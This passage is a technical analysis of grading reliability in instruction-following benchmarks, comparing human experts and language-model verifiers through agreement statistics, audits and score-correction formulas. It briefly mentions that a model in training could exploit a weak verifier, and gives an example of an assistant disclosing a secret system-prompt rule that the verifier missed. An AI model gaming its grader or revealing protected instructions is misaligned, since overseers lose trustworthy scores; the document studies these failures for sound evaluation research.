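Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether a few harsh graders or badly written criteria caused most of the disagreement, in which case a benchmark's developers could fix it by replacing them. Their statistical model attributed 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, and left the remaining 81.8% unexplained.

The 81.8% overstates how much physicians disagreed. The model has no term for the quality of the individual response, so the remainder also includes cases where physicians agreed that one response was good and another bad. By a rough calculation, about three-fifths of the total variation comes from physicians judging the same response differently on the same criterion. When two graders split, their verdicts (1 and 0) have a variance of 0.5, so a disagreement rate of 22.5% produces an average variance of about 0.11 within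 cases, out of a total variance of 0.18.

Replacing harsh or lenient graders would not reduce disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing bad criteria doesn't look much more promising, since the criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical model. Disagreement was highest for cases about seeking more context from the user (30.0%) and lowest for those about hedging (19.2%).

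Several features of the cases did matter:

- Physicians split more often on borderline responses than on clearly good or bad ones. This is partly built into the measure, because a case with mixed verdicts counts as borderline, but a weaker effect remained after a correction for this.
- Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the prompt multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.
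- Criteria with more normative wording, which ask whether something is appropriate or adequate, divided physicians slightly more than factual ones.

The second finding is the most useful for rubric writers, because they can add missing context to a prompt but can't remove uncertainty from medicine. However, each of these effects explains at most about 3% of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also used features such as length and wording to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. When given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model using these features identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubric writers therefore can't count on spotting contentious cases in advance and have to collect second verdicts to find them.

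There is less evidence on which instructions people disagree about. Wen and colleagues compared human verdicts with the study's final labels and found an F1 score of 0.923 for constraints that the response followed and 0.744 for violations. For violations, people did best on single-turn instructions (0.782) and worst on multi-turn ones (0.710). The multi-turn conversations averaged 3.2 turns, while those in AdvancedIF's carried-context category averaged 7.7, so human graders may have at least as much trouble with those.

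Studies of language models suggest that subjective criteria are harder to judge. Wen and colleagues found that verifiers had more difficulty with constraints on style and situation than with objective constraints. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, the two models disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth. People may well show the same pattern, but these results do not establish it.

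ComplexConstraints would be a good place to check whether experts agree, because Mehta and colleagues labelled every criterion as objective or subjective. However, Surge AI's dataset card lists no column for these labels, so other researchers would have to recreate them. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend calculating kappa separately for each criterion to find the unreliable ones. This works for HealthBench because the same 34 criteria recur across thousands of cases, but each AdvancedIF criterion belongs to a single prompt. For AdvancedIF, researchers would have to group similar criteria, such as those about tone or length, or have people grade many models' responses to the same prompt.

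### How disagreement limits a test of the verifier

Researchers test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, so the experts' mistakes count against it. Suppose two experts disagree on 12% of criteria, as in the kappa example, and each criterion has a correct answer. If the experts are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each is wrong on about 6.4% of criteria, because 2 × 0.064 × 0.936 = 0.12. A perfect verifier would then agree with either expert on only about 93.6% of criteria.

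In the example, the perfect verifier agrees with each expert more often (93.6%) than the experts agree with each other (88%), so human agreement is not the strict ceiling for verifiers that people often describe. However, the test can't show any improvement beyond 93.6%, because a verifier could score higher only by making the same mistakes as the expert whose verdicts serve as the answer key.

Without a figure for how often experts agree with each other, o3-mini's 86.4% agreement with human experts is harder to interpret. If two experts would agree on 97% of the same criteria, o3-mini makes many mistakes that an expert would not. If they would agree on only 88%, roughly the rate implied by IF-RewardBench's first labelling, o3-mini agrees with an expert almost as often as another expert would.

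Even in the second case, the verifier might not be as good as an expert. Borgohain and Mariathas note that GPT-4.1, the verifier in HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But two graders can agree with a third equally often and still make quite different mistakes. An expert's mistakes might be scattered, while a verifier's might all favour long responses or a particular model. More accurate expert labels help to expose such a pattern. If several experts discuss each disputed verdict, fewer individual slips remain in the labels, and researchers can be more confident that the remaining disagreements are the verifier's errors.

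### Why agreement is not correctness

The calculation above assumed that experts make mistakes independently. When they make the same mistakes, they can agree often and still get many verdicts wrong.

In *Quality Action Assurance*, Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between examiners could hide factual errors in a clinical exam. Final-year medical students treated a sick child in a virtual-reality simulation. Four clinical examiners independently graded the same 30 students, describing aloud what they saw and why they gave each grade. The researchers then checked these descriptions against a record of the students' actions.

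The examiners agreed well by the usual standards. Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can also give partial credit for near misses, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.86. Yet 73 of the 120 transcripts (61%) contained at least one factual error. In half of the 104 errors, the examiner described something that never happened, and in the other half the examiner confused who was involved, for example by attributing a parent's statement to the child. One examiner marked a student down for requesting a lumbar puncture, which the student had not done. Different examiners sometimes made the same error about the same student.

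Only 53 of the 104 errors affected a grade, so the consequences were smaller than the 61% might suggest. Correcting the errors lowered the pass mark from 46.3% to 45.2% and moved one student from fail to pass.

People who grade text should make fewer factual errors than the examiners did, because they can reread a response instead of watching events unfold under time pressure. But two graders could still make the same error. If a song in the final list first appeared eight turns earlier, two tired graders might both miss it and confidently agree that all the songs are new.

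A benchmark's developers can test for such errors without more experts. When a program can check a constraint by counting, they can compare the human verdicts with the program's. For other constraints, they can check the graders' reasons. In He and colleagues' verifier-training data, the experts wrote a short justification for each verdict, such as "8 hikes are included", which a second person could check. Neither method works well for tone or helpfulness, because there may be no fact to check, and agreement between independent graders is then the best evidence.

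### What to do when experts disagree

Developers can rewrite a disputed criterion, let another expert decide, drop it, or keep it and report the disagreement. The first pair of raters in the kappa table shows how much this choice can matter. Each expert marked 88 of the 100 criteria as met, so either one alone would have given a pass rate of 88%. But only 82 criteria were met according to both experts, while 94 were met according to at least one.

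Rewriting a criterion makes most sense when the experts understood its wording differently, much as the author and the verifier did with the "avoid alliteration" criterion in ComplexConstraints. The score can then rise or fall, because the new criterion measures something slightly different. Rewriting can also change a criterion too much. Replacing "has a warm tone" with "greets the user by name" would improve agreement, but it would also pass a cold reply that begins with the user's name.

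Training the graders is an alternative to rewriting the criteria. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a university course in which instructors grade research proposals on 36 criteria. The instructors clarified the definitions before the course began, and they discuss difficult cases in calibration sessions. This works for human graders, but a language model grading the same work doesn't take part in the sessions. Any convention the graders agree on has to go into the criterion or the verifier's instructions, or the verifier will be tested against a rule it was never given.

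If a third expert decides the 12 disputed verdicts, the pass rate can end up anywhere from 82% to 94%, and the labels on the disputed criteria reflect one person's judgement. Some projects rely less on a single referee. In Learning Commons' *development process*, which describes how educators scored a set of texts, the final scores come from a Dawid–Skene model. This statistical method jointly estimates each rater's reliability and the most likely correct labels, giving more weight to more reliable raters. It cannot correct an error that most of the raters share. Whichever method they use, developers should publish the level of agreement from before the disputes were settled, because afterwards there is no disagreement left to measure.

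Dropping the disputed criteria raises the pass rate to 82/88, or 93%, without any change in the responses. Under the all-criteria rule, removing a criterion can raise a model's score but never lower it. The larger problem is the loss of validity. If the disputed criteria are mostly about tone, relevance and judgement, a benchmark that drops them becomes more like IFEval, whose countable constraints rubrics were supposed to improve on.

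Dropping disputed items also makes a test of verifiers easier. Wen and colleagues test whether verifiers can rank pairs of responses, and they kept a pair only if two annotators confirmed which response was better. This left 71.2% of the pairs. The filtering is a reasonable way to get trustworthy labels, but verifiers will probably do worse on ordinary responses, which include unclear cases.

Reporting the spread keeps all the criteria and shows how much the score depends on the disputed ones. In the example, developers would publish a pass rate of 82% if both experts must mark a criterion as met and 94% if one is enough. The range is much wider under the all-criteria rule. If each prompt had 7.6 criteria, as in AdvancedIF, and failures were independent, 22% to 62% of prompts would pass (0.82^7.6 and 0.94^7.6). Real failures cluster, so the actual range would probably be narrower.

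Disagreement between experts should affect comparisons between models less than it affects scores, because a strict reading of a criterion lowers every model's score, though not equally. If experts tend to disagree about one model's writing style, its rank may depend on whose verdicts the developers use. The developers could check this by ranking the models once with the strict verdicts and once with the lenient ones.

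## Testing the verifier criterion by criterion

o3-mini's 86.4% agreement with human experts does not show how many violations it misses. A proper test reports its errors on met and violated criteria separately.

### How to audit a verifier

To audit a verifier, researchers take responses it has already graded, pair each with a single criterion, and ask people to judge a sample of these pairs, labeling the criterion as met or violated. The labelers should not see the verifier's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the response, because either could sway them.

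Drawing the pairs at random wastes much of this labour. If a verifier marks 85% of criteria as met, a random sample of 200 pairs contains only about 30 that it marked as violated. Auditors therefore oversample the rarer verdict. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) did this when testing verifiers for a benchmark in which models write documents section by section. The study spread 305 pairs across constraint types and an earlier verifier's verdicts, then gave people the same criterion and passage that the verifier had read.

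Oversampling distorts the error rates unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose a verifier has graded 1,000 criteria, and people label 100 pairs for each verdict.

| Verifier's verdict | All verdicts | Labelled by people | Truly met | Truly violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 850 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Violated | 150 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The verifier's specificity is 0.61 when the sample is weighted to match the full set of verdicts. The sample contains 78 true violations, of which the verifier caught 70, giving an unweighted specificity of 0.90. But each labelled "met" verdict represents 8.5 verdicts in the full set, and each labelled "violated" verdict represents only 1.5, so the weighted counts are 105 violations caught and 68 missed. Weighting raises the verifier's sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.95.

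The corrected specificity depends heavily on the eight false passes. With 100 "met" verdicts labelled, the 95% interval for the share that are wrong runs from about 4% to 15%, so the specificity could plausibly be between 0.45 and 0.75. If people labelled 400 "met" verdicts and found the same error rate, the range would narrow to between 0.53 and 0.68. Most of the labels may therefore still need to go to "met" verdicts, even though they are more common, because all the false passes are among them.

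Two recent papers on rubrics report errors in this way. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail, and deliberately omits accuracy. It also grades different versions of the same output in separate batches so that the verifier can't compare them. *RubricCraft* (2026), which covers spreadsheet tasks, reports false-pass and false-fail rates, and regrades the same outputs three times to count the verdicts that change.

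An audit should also include a baseline that never reads the response. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used one on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies that people had rated on a scale. A constant prediction matched 60.0% of the human ratings, while three language models that read the replies matched between 39.2% and 54.6%.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points to a related problem. A simple predictor given only the rubric text could predict a verifier's verdicts better than chance. This might be harmless, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even perfect verdicts would be partly predictable. An auditor could check by predicting the human labels from the same text. If the verdicts were much easier to predict than the labels, the verifier would probably be relying on the wording of the criterion instead of checking the response.

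### What accuracy hides on AdvancedIF

He et al. compared six verifiers with expert labels on a held-out set. The last column of the table is stricter than the others because a prompt counts as correct only if the verifier gets every criterion right.

| Verifier | Accuracy | F1, met | F1, violated | Macro-F1, criteria | Macro-F1, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.685 | 0.804 | 0.740 |
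| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.872 | 0.920 | 0.679 | 0.799 | 0.716 |
| o3-mini | 0.864 | 0.916 | 0.633 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.846 | 0.909 | 0.506 | 0.707 | 0.515 |
| Maverick, supervised stage | 0.836 | 0.900 | 0.535 | 0.718 | 0.656 |
| Maverick, both stages | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.591 | 0.748 | 0.728 |

The verifiers' accuracies are within four points of each other, but their F1 scores on violated criteria span 18 points. Accuracy makes the verifiers look better and more alike than they are.

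Based on a rough reconstruction from the published figures, o3-mini and the expert agreed that about 745 of every 1,000 criteria were met and 118 were violated, and they disagreed on the other 137. So at least one of them reported a violation in about 255 cases, and both did in fewer than half of those.

The figures do not show how many of the 137 disagreements were false passes, because accuracy and both F1 scores depend only on the total number of errors. o3-mini's specificity would be 118/255, or 0.46, if all 137 were false passes, 0.63 if half were, and 1 if none were. A verifier that marked every criterion as met would have an accuracy between 0.75 and 0.88 on the same criteria, so o3-mini's 0.864 might not beat it. He et al. could settle this by publishing the number of false passes.

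The last two rows of the table describe a verifier that He and colleagues trained because a model in training could easily exploit the untrained Maverick. Maverick first learned, through supervised training on about 5,000 prompts, to reproduce the experts' verdicts and written justifications. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where it wrote its own reasons and verdicts and received a reward equal to the share of verdicts that matched the expert's.

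Prompt-level macro-F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the supervised stage and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on single criteria fell slightly in the supervised stage and ended only 0.2 points above where it started. F1 on violated criteria rose from 0.506 to 0.591, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the training had failed.

The trained verifier scores higher than o3-mini on whole prompts (0.728 against 0.706) but lower on single criteria (0.748 against 0.775). One possible reason is that its mistakes are concentrated in fewer prompts, which would leave more prompts graded without any error. The difference on whole prompts could also be due to chance, since He and colleagues do not report the size of the held-out set. The trained verifier also had the advantage of training on labels from the same expert pool as the test labels, so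 it may have learned grading conventions that would not help it on another benchmark.

### Violations in other test sets

IF-RewardBench tests the same skill more broadly. Its 842 instructions include single-turn requests, longer conversations and system prompts. Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 responses, but all the responses to a given instruction come from one model, so they differ less in writing style. Verifiers judge each constraint, and responses are ranked by how many constraints they are judged to meet. Wen and colleagues tested both language models and people who had not helped build the dataset. The table shows selected results. A rank correlation of 1 means the verifier's ranking fully matches the labelled preferences, and 0 means there is no relation.

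| Verifier | F1, met | F1, violated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

Gemini-3-Pro is almost as good as people at recognising met constraints but 6.3 points behind them on violations. Llama-3.3-70B is 8 points behind people on met constraints and 41 behind on violations. The best model comes closest to people on multi-turn instructions (0.688 against 0.710), mainly because people do worse there. Its score on violations there is about the same as on single-turn instructions.

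Wen and colleagues compared types of constraint by correlating verdicts with labels, using a measure that allows for unequal shares of violations. Verifiers did best on numerical and format constraints and fell furthest behind people on style and the social situation. Instructions whose parts depend on one another, such as a sequence of steps or a choice between conditions, were harder than plain lists of requirements.

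Verifiers also ranked responses less well when an instruction had more constraints or the conversation had at least four turns, so AdvancedIF's longer conversations are probably among the harder cases. Performance also dipped unexpectedly on two-turn conversations with fewer than three constraints. Wen and colleagues traced this dip to verifiers that failed to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, a mistake that could also affect AdvancedIF's system-prompt category.

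Responses from stronger models were also harder to rank. This may matter for leaderboards, which mostly compare strong models. It does not clearly show that individual verdicts become less accurate, because strong models write responses of more even quality, and closely matched responses are harder to rank even if the verifier's error rate stays the same.

#### Partial violations and unstable verdicts

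With a yes-or-no criterion, the verifier must mark a partly satisfied constraint as either met or unmet. MCJudgeBench labels these cases separately, with 555 constraints marked "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". Lee and colleagues also measured how many verdicts changed when a verifier graded the same response five times with random sampling, when they rearranged the grading instructions, and when they reworded the response without changing the correct labels. The table shows the results for the commercial models.

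| Verifier | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed over five runs | Changed with instructions | Changed with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
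| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

A verifier that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 555/653 (0.850). Only two of the nine runs in the table did better. The runs' macro-F1 scores are far above the 0.31 that constant "yes" answers would get, so the models clearly detect some failures, though this does little to raise their accuracy.

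All the verifiers that Lee and colleagues examined label by label were weakest on "partial" cases, which they tended to label "yes". On AdvancedIF, this tendency would produce false passes. In the hiking example, a verifier that labeled partial cases "yes" would have passed the headers that were only bold. The size of the effect is uncertain because the dataset has only 33 partial cases.

The rewording tests made small changes to the response, such as replacing "glows" with "shimmers" or swapping two independent sentences. They also changed the grading instructions by reordering the constraints, reformatting them or reordering the sections. In the table, these changes altered between 3% and 9% of verdicts. Lee and colleagues found that the changes often corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong, so the average score can stay stable even when many verdicts change.

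### Why some tests find violations easier

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SEQUOR*. They tested four candidate verifiers for a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, and all four recognised violations more reliably than compliance. GPT-oss-120B, the one they adopted, gave the right verdict on 98.8% of violating responses and 88.3% of compliant ones. Across the four, accuracy was at least 98% on violating responses and ranged from 85% to 91% on compliant ones.

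The way they built the test probably explains much of this. They paired constraints with tasks and asked a model to write one response that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. A model told to break a rule is likely to break it blatantly. If the rule is "use only capital letters", it can write the whole answer in lower case, whereas a model trying to comply might miss a single heading. Deliberate violations therefore don't represent well the failures that a benchmark records.

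The labels may also make compliance look harder to recognise than it is. Canaverde and colleagues took each label from the instruction given to the writing model and checked only a subset by hand. If the model was told to satisfy a constraint but failed, the constraint would still be labelled "met", and a verifier that correctly detected the failure would be marked wrong.

They had also removed subjective constraints, keeping a constraint only if three language models agreed, in at least 70% of tasks, on whether responses followed it. Those three models were among the four candidates they later tested. The filter suited a benchmark that needs consistent grading, but it excluded many of the style constraints that verifiers had trouble judging in IF-RewardBench. Each test also checked a response against just one constraint, with no earlier conversation.

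F1 scores depend on the share of responses that are violations. Half of the SEQUOR test responses were violations, which would give GPT-oss-120B an F1 of about 0.94 on violations. If only 25.4% were, as in IF-RewardBench, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 0.85, because more of the reported violations would be compliant responses flagged by mistake. That is still well above Gemini-3-Pro's 0.681, so the share of violations explains only part of the difference. The rest is presumably because SEQUOR's violations are easier to detect and its constraints are clearer.

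Verifiers also did well in another test. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labeled pairs of outputs and criteria. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives violations the same weight as met criteria.

| Output | Average length | Best verifier | Its score | People |
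|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Records of coding sessions | 49,400 tokens | GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |

The team kept its criteria unusually clean by removing any that called for subjective preference, combined several conditions or could not be settled from the available evidence. The human scores may be slightly inflated, because the annotators' own labels helped determine the final labels. A strong model still came close to people on both kinds of output, which suggests that unclear criteria cause a good part of the trouble elsewhere.

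The remaining errors can be subtle. In one example, a coding assistant's hidden system prompt forbids it from revealing passwords and keys, and a second rule forbids it from mentioning the first. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses but cites the first rule as its reason. The criterion requires the assistant not to quote or paraphrase its system prompt. The verifier marks this as met because the assistant protected the key, even though the assistant disclosed the rule.

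Clear factual criteria also help much smaller verifiers. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), people and models judged whether image captions supported, contradicted or omitted particular facts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.89 with the human majority, compared with 0.94 between the human annotators. Contradictions were the hardest label, with an F1 of 0.87 against 0.92 for supported facts. IF-RewardBench is the closer comparison for AdvancedIF, which mixes tone, format and carried-over instructions.

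### What makes a verifier more accurate

Showing the verifier only the relevant passage produced one of the largest measured improvements. In their audit, Goldstein and colleagues first gave each verifier the full request and the whole document, then only the text that the criterion applied to and a short description of what that section was supposed to contain. The criterion was truly met in 227 of the 305 pairs and violated in the other 78.

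| Verifier | Text shown | Met criteria recognised | Violations caught | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 224 of 227 | 10 of 78 | 0.77 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant passage | 221 of 227 | 33 of 78 | 0.83 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 205 of 227 | 4 of 78 | 0.69 | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 131 of 227 | 49 of 78 | 0.59 | 0.558 |

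When given the whole document, both verifiers passed nearly every criterion. Giving them the relevant passage instead raised macro-F1 by 19 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen. Gemma caught 23 more violations and wrongly failed three more criteria. Qwen caught 45 more violations but wrongly failed another 74 criteria, so its accuracy fell even as its macro-F1 rose. Gemma with the relevant passage was the best combination, but it still missed 45 of the 78 violations. These counts describe only the sample, which Goldstein and colleagues stratified by verdict and did not reweight to represent the whole benchmark.

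The remedy suits documents with labelled sections better than it suits conversations. The verifier has to read earlier messages to check whether a list repeats a song, and it has to read the entire response to check a limit on exclamation points. AdvancedIF could still remove irrelevant turns for some criteria, but somebody would have to decide which ones, and removing a relevant turn would hide evidence the verifier needs.

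AdvancedIF's verifier receives the whole rubric at once, which is cheaper than grading one criterion at a time. Peng and colleagues found that grading several criteria together reduced accuracy, while Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions with both methods.

#### Code for what can be counted

Programs can check the constraints that need no judgement. One MCJudgeBench instruction requires two sentences without the letter "e", but the response includes the words "near", "lone" and "tree". A line of code would find the violation every time. Goldstein and colleagues use code to check language, capitalisation, emoji and word counts, and a language model to judge the content.

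They did not measure how much this improves accuracy overall. The gain may be modest, because verifiers already do best on numerical and format constraints. Even so, AdvancedIF could remove one source of error by checking its counting criteria with code.

#### Reasoning and repeated runs

Letting a verifier reason before it answers usually helps. In MCJudgeBench, reasoning raised macro-F1 by 1.8 to 5.1 points for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. In IF-RewardBench, turning reasoning off lowered the rank correlation of GLM-4.6, an open model, from 0.422 to 0.284. The effect of reasoning on stability was less predictable. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, became more accurate with reasoning, but the share of its verdicts that changed over five runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1%.

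Running the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can smooth out such changes. Wen and colleagues found that five runs raised GLM-4.6's rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, and that further runs added nothing. Qwen-3-32B gained only about 0.01. Peng and colleagues also found diminishing returns from voting.

Voting across runs corrects only the errors that vary from run to run, and many errors are the same each time. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 mini with experts on more than 3,400 pairs from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. The model's verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2% of criteria (kappa 0.943), but its kappa with the experts was only 0.581. The model therefore repeated most of its disagreements with the experts, and voting over more runs would not have removed them.

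Tkachenko and colleagues, who lacked the experts' professional training, also regraded 367 of the criteria. They agreed with the experts on 64.0% of these, while GPT-5 mini agreed on 72.5%. An auditor who used the researchers' labels as the answer key would have marked the model wrong on many verdicts that the experts agreed with. On specialised tasks, the choice of labellers can therefore matter as much as the number of labels.

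#### Several verifiers

Combining verifiers from different companies should help if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 5,003 pairs from seven benchmarks, using three language models and two "decision models", classifiers that return probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any text. When Jev, one of the classifiers, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched.

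They then simulated a cascade, in which a classifier grades the cases where its confidence is high and a language model grades the rest. The best cascade was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single verifier, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight. Falling back on the companies' more expensive models didn't help, because those models made the same errors. The cascade mainly saves money, since the language models cost between 29 and 325 times as much as Jev when they graded one criterion at a time.

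Some of these shared errors may be faults in the human labels. Most of the data were ratings on a scale, and the raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention. The result is less certain for yes-or-no criteria, which made up only two of the nine sets. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between two language models as a substitute for human labels.

None of these tests covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, the verifier behind Mercor's current AdvancedIF scores. He et al. already have a set of expert labels, which they used to compare o3-mini with other models. Running Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same set would require no new expert labeling, and readers would learn far more from its false passes and false fails than from another accuracy figure.

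## Working out what verifier error does to the score

A verifier's sensitivity and specificity determine how far its mistakes move a benchmark score, and in which direction. Since AdvancedIF's official score counts whole prompts, both rates apply here to whole responses instead of single criteria. The reported pass rate adds the compliant responses it rightly passes to the flawed ones it wrongly passes:

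reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a verifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. If a model truly meets every criterion on 70% of prompts, the verifier correctly passes 63% (0.70 × 0.90) and wrongly passes another 6% (0.30 × 0.20), so the model scores 69%. A model with a true rate of 85% scores 79.5%, so the real gap of 15 points shrinks to 10.5.

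Any other gap would shrink by the same proportion. Replacing a flawed response with a compliant one raises the chance of a pass from 20% to 90%, so each extra point of true performance adds only 0.7 points to the score. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on the response.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect verifier overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The score matches the true rate when that rate is (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 67% in this example. A model with a true rate of 40% would score 48%, while the model with a true rate of 85% scores 79.5%.

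Anyone who knows both error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the stronger model this gives (0.795 − 0.20)/0.70, or 85%. The answer depends heavily on the error rates. With the same two rates, GPT-5's 77.9% on AdvancedIF would mean a true rate of 83%. If sensitivity were 0.95 and specificity 0.60, the true rate would be 69%, and if they were 0.85 and 0.95, it would be 91%. He et al. publish neither rate for whole prompts, so readers cannot tell which of these is closest.

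### When error rates differ between models

A verifier with the same error rates for every model shrinks the gaps between their scores but keeps the models in the right order on average. A verifier can reverse that order on average only if its error rates differ between models, as in this example.

| Model | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 76.0% |
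| B | 77% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 78.5% |

Model B is 3 points behind Model A but scores 2.5 points ahead, because the verifier passes 40% of B's flawed responses and only 20% of A's.

This can happen even if the verifier is not biased toward B's style. Under the all-criteria rule, a flawed response passes only if the verifier misses every violation in it, so responses with only one violation are the hardest failures to catch. On an eight-criterion rubric, a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.50 and independent errors across criteria would pass 43% of responses that violate one criterion (0.98⁷ × 0.50) but only 11% of those that violate three (0.98⁵ × 0.50³). If B usually violates one criterion when it fails and A usually violates several, a larger share of B's failures will pass.

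### How errors build up across a rubric

The all-criteria rule also makes false failures more common, because a compliant response passes only if the verifier marks every criterion as met. If the verifier's errors are independent, the response's chance of passing is the verifier's sensitivity on a single criterion raised to the power of the number of criteria. The table shows this for eight criteria, about the average in AdvancedIF, and for 21, about the average in ComplexConstraints.

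| Sensitivity on single criteria | Perfect response passes, 8 criteria | Perfect response passes, 21 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.916 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 65% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 81% |

If false passes made up half of o3-mini's errors, its sensitivity would be 0.916. Even a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.98 would fail a third of perfect responses to a typical ComplexConstraints prompt.

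The published AdvancedIF scores show that this simple model cannot be right for o3-mini at 0.916. Under it, even a flawless model would pass only about 52% of the single-turn prompts, which average 7.44 criteria each, yet GPT-5 scored 86.9%. If the verdicts are independent, o3-mini must have marked about 98% of criteria as met to produce that score (0.869^(1/7.44) = 0.981).

The more likely explanation is that o3-mini's sensitivity on GPT-5's responses was well above 0.916, perhaps with some clustering of its mistakes in a few prompts. Clustering could be the whole explanation only if it were extreme. Even if GPT-5 had met every criterion, a sensitivity of 0.916 would mean that o3-mini wrongly failed 8.4% of them, and all of those mistakes would have to fall within the 13.1% of prompts that failed. In those prompts, o3-mini would have wrongly failed nearly two-thirds of the criteria.

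Some clustering is plausible because of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a response influences every verdict on it. Rao and Callison-Burch graded one criterion at a time in their main runs partly to avoid this, whereas AdvancedIF's verifier reads the whole rubric at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports halo in 12 language models that scored essays on several traits. The remaining correlation between a model's scores for different traits of one essay averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of essays with comparable human scores, the models mostly showed less halo than the human raters.

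Verifier errors also cluster on difficult items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models gave the wrong label on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If a verifier consistently misreads a criterion in a rubric, every model being evaluated tends to fail that prompt. This lowers the highest score any model can reach but does little to change the ranking.

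### What o3-mini's published figures leave open

For each label, F1 equals 2A/(2A + E), where A is the share of criteria that both the verifier and the expert give that label and E is the share on which they disagree. We can calculate from o3-mini's two F1 scores that E is 13.7%, but not how many of these disagreements are false passes. The table shows how three possible splits between false passes and false fails would affect a criterion pass rate.

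| Split of the errors | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | True share met | Reported share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false failures | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| All false passes | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 74.5% | 88.2% |

On the held-out set, the criterion pass rate measured by o3-mini could therefore have been anywhere from almost 14 points too low to almost 14 points too high. The amount of compression is also uncertain. A true gap of 10 points between two models' criterion pass rates would appear as anything from 4.6 to 8.4 points.

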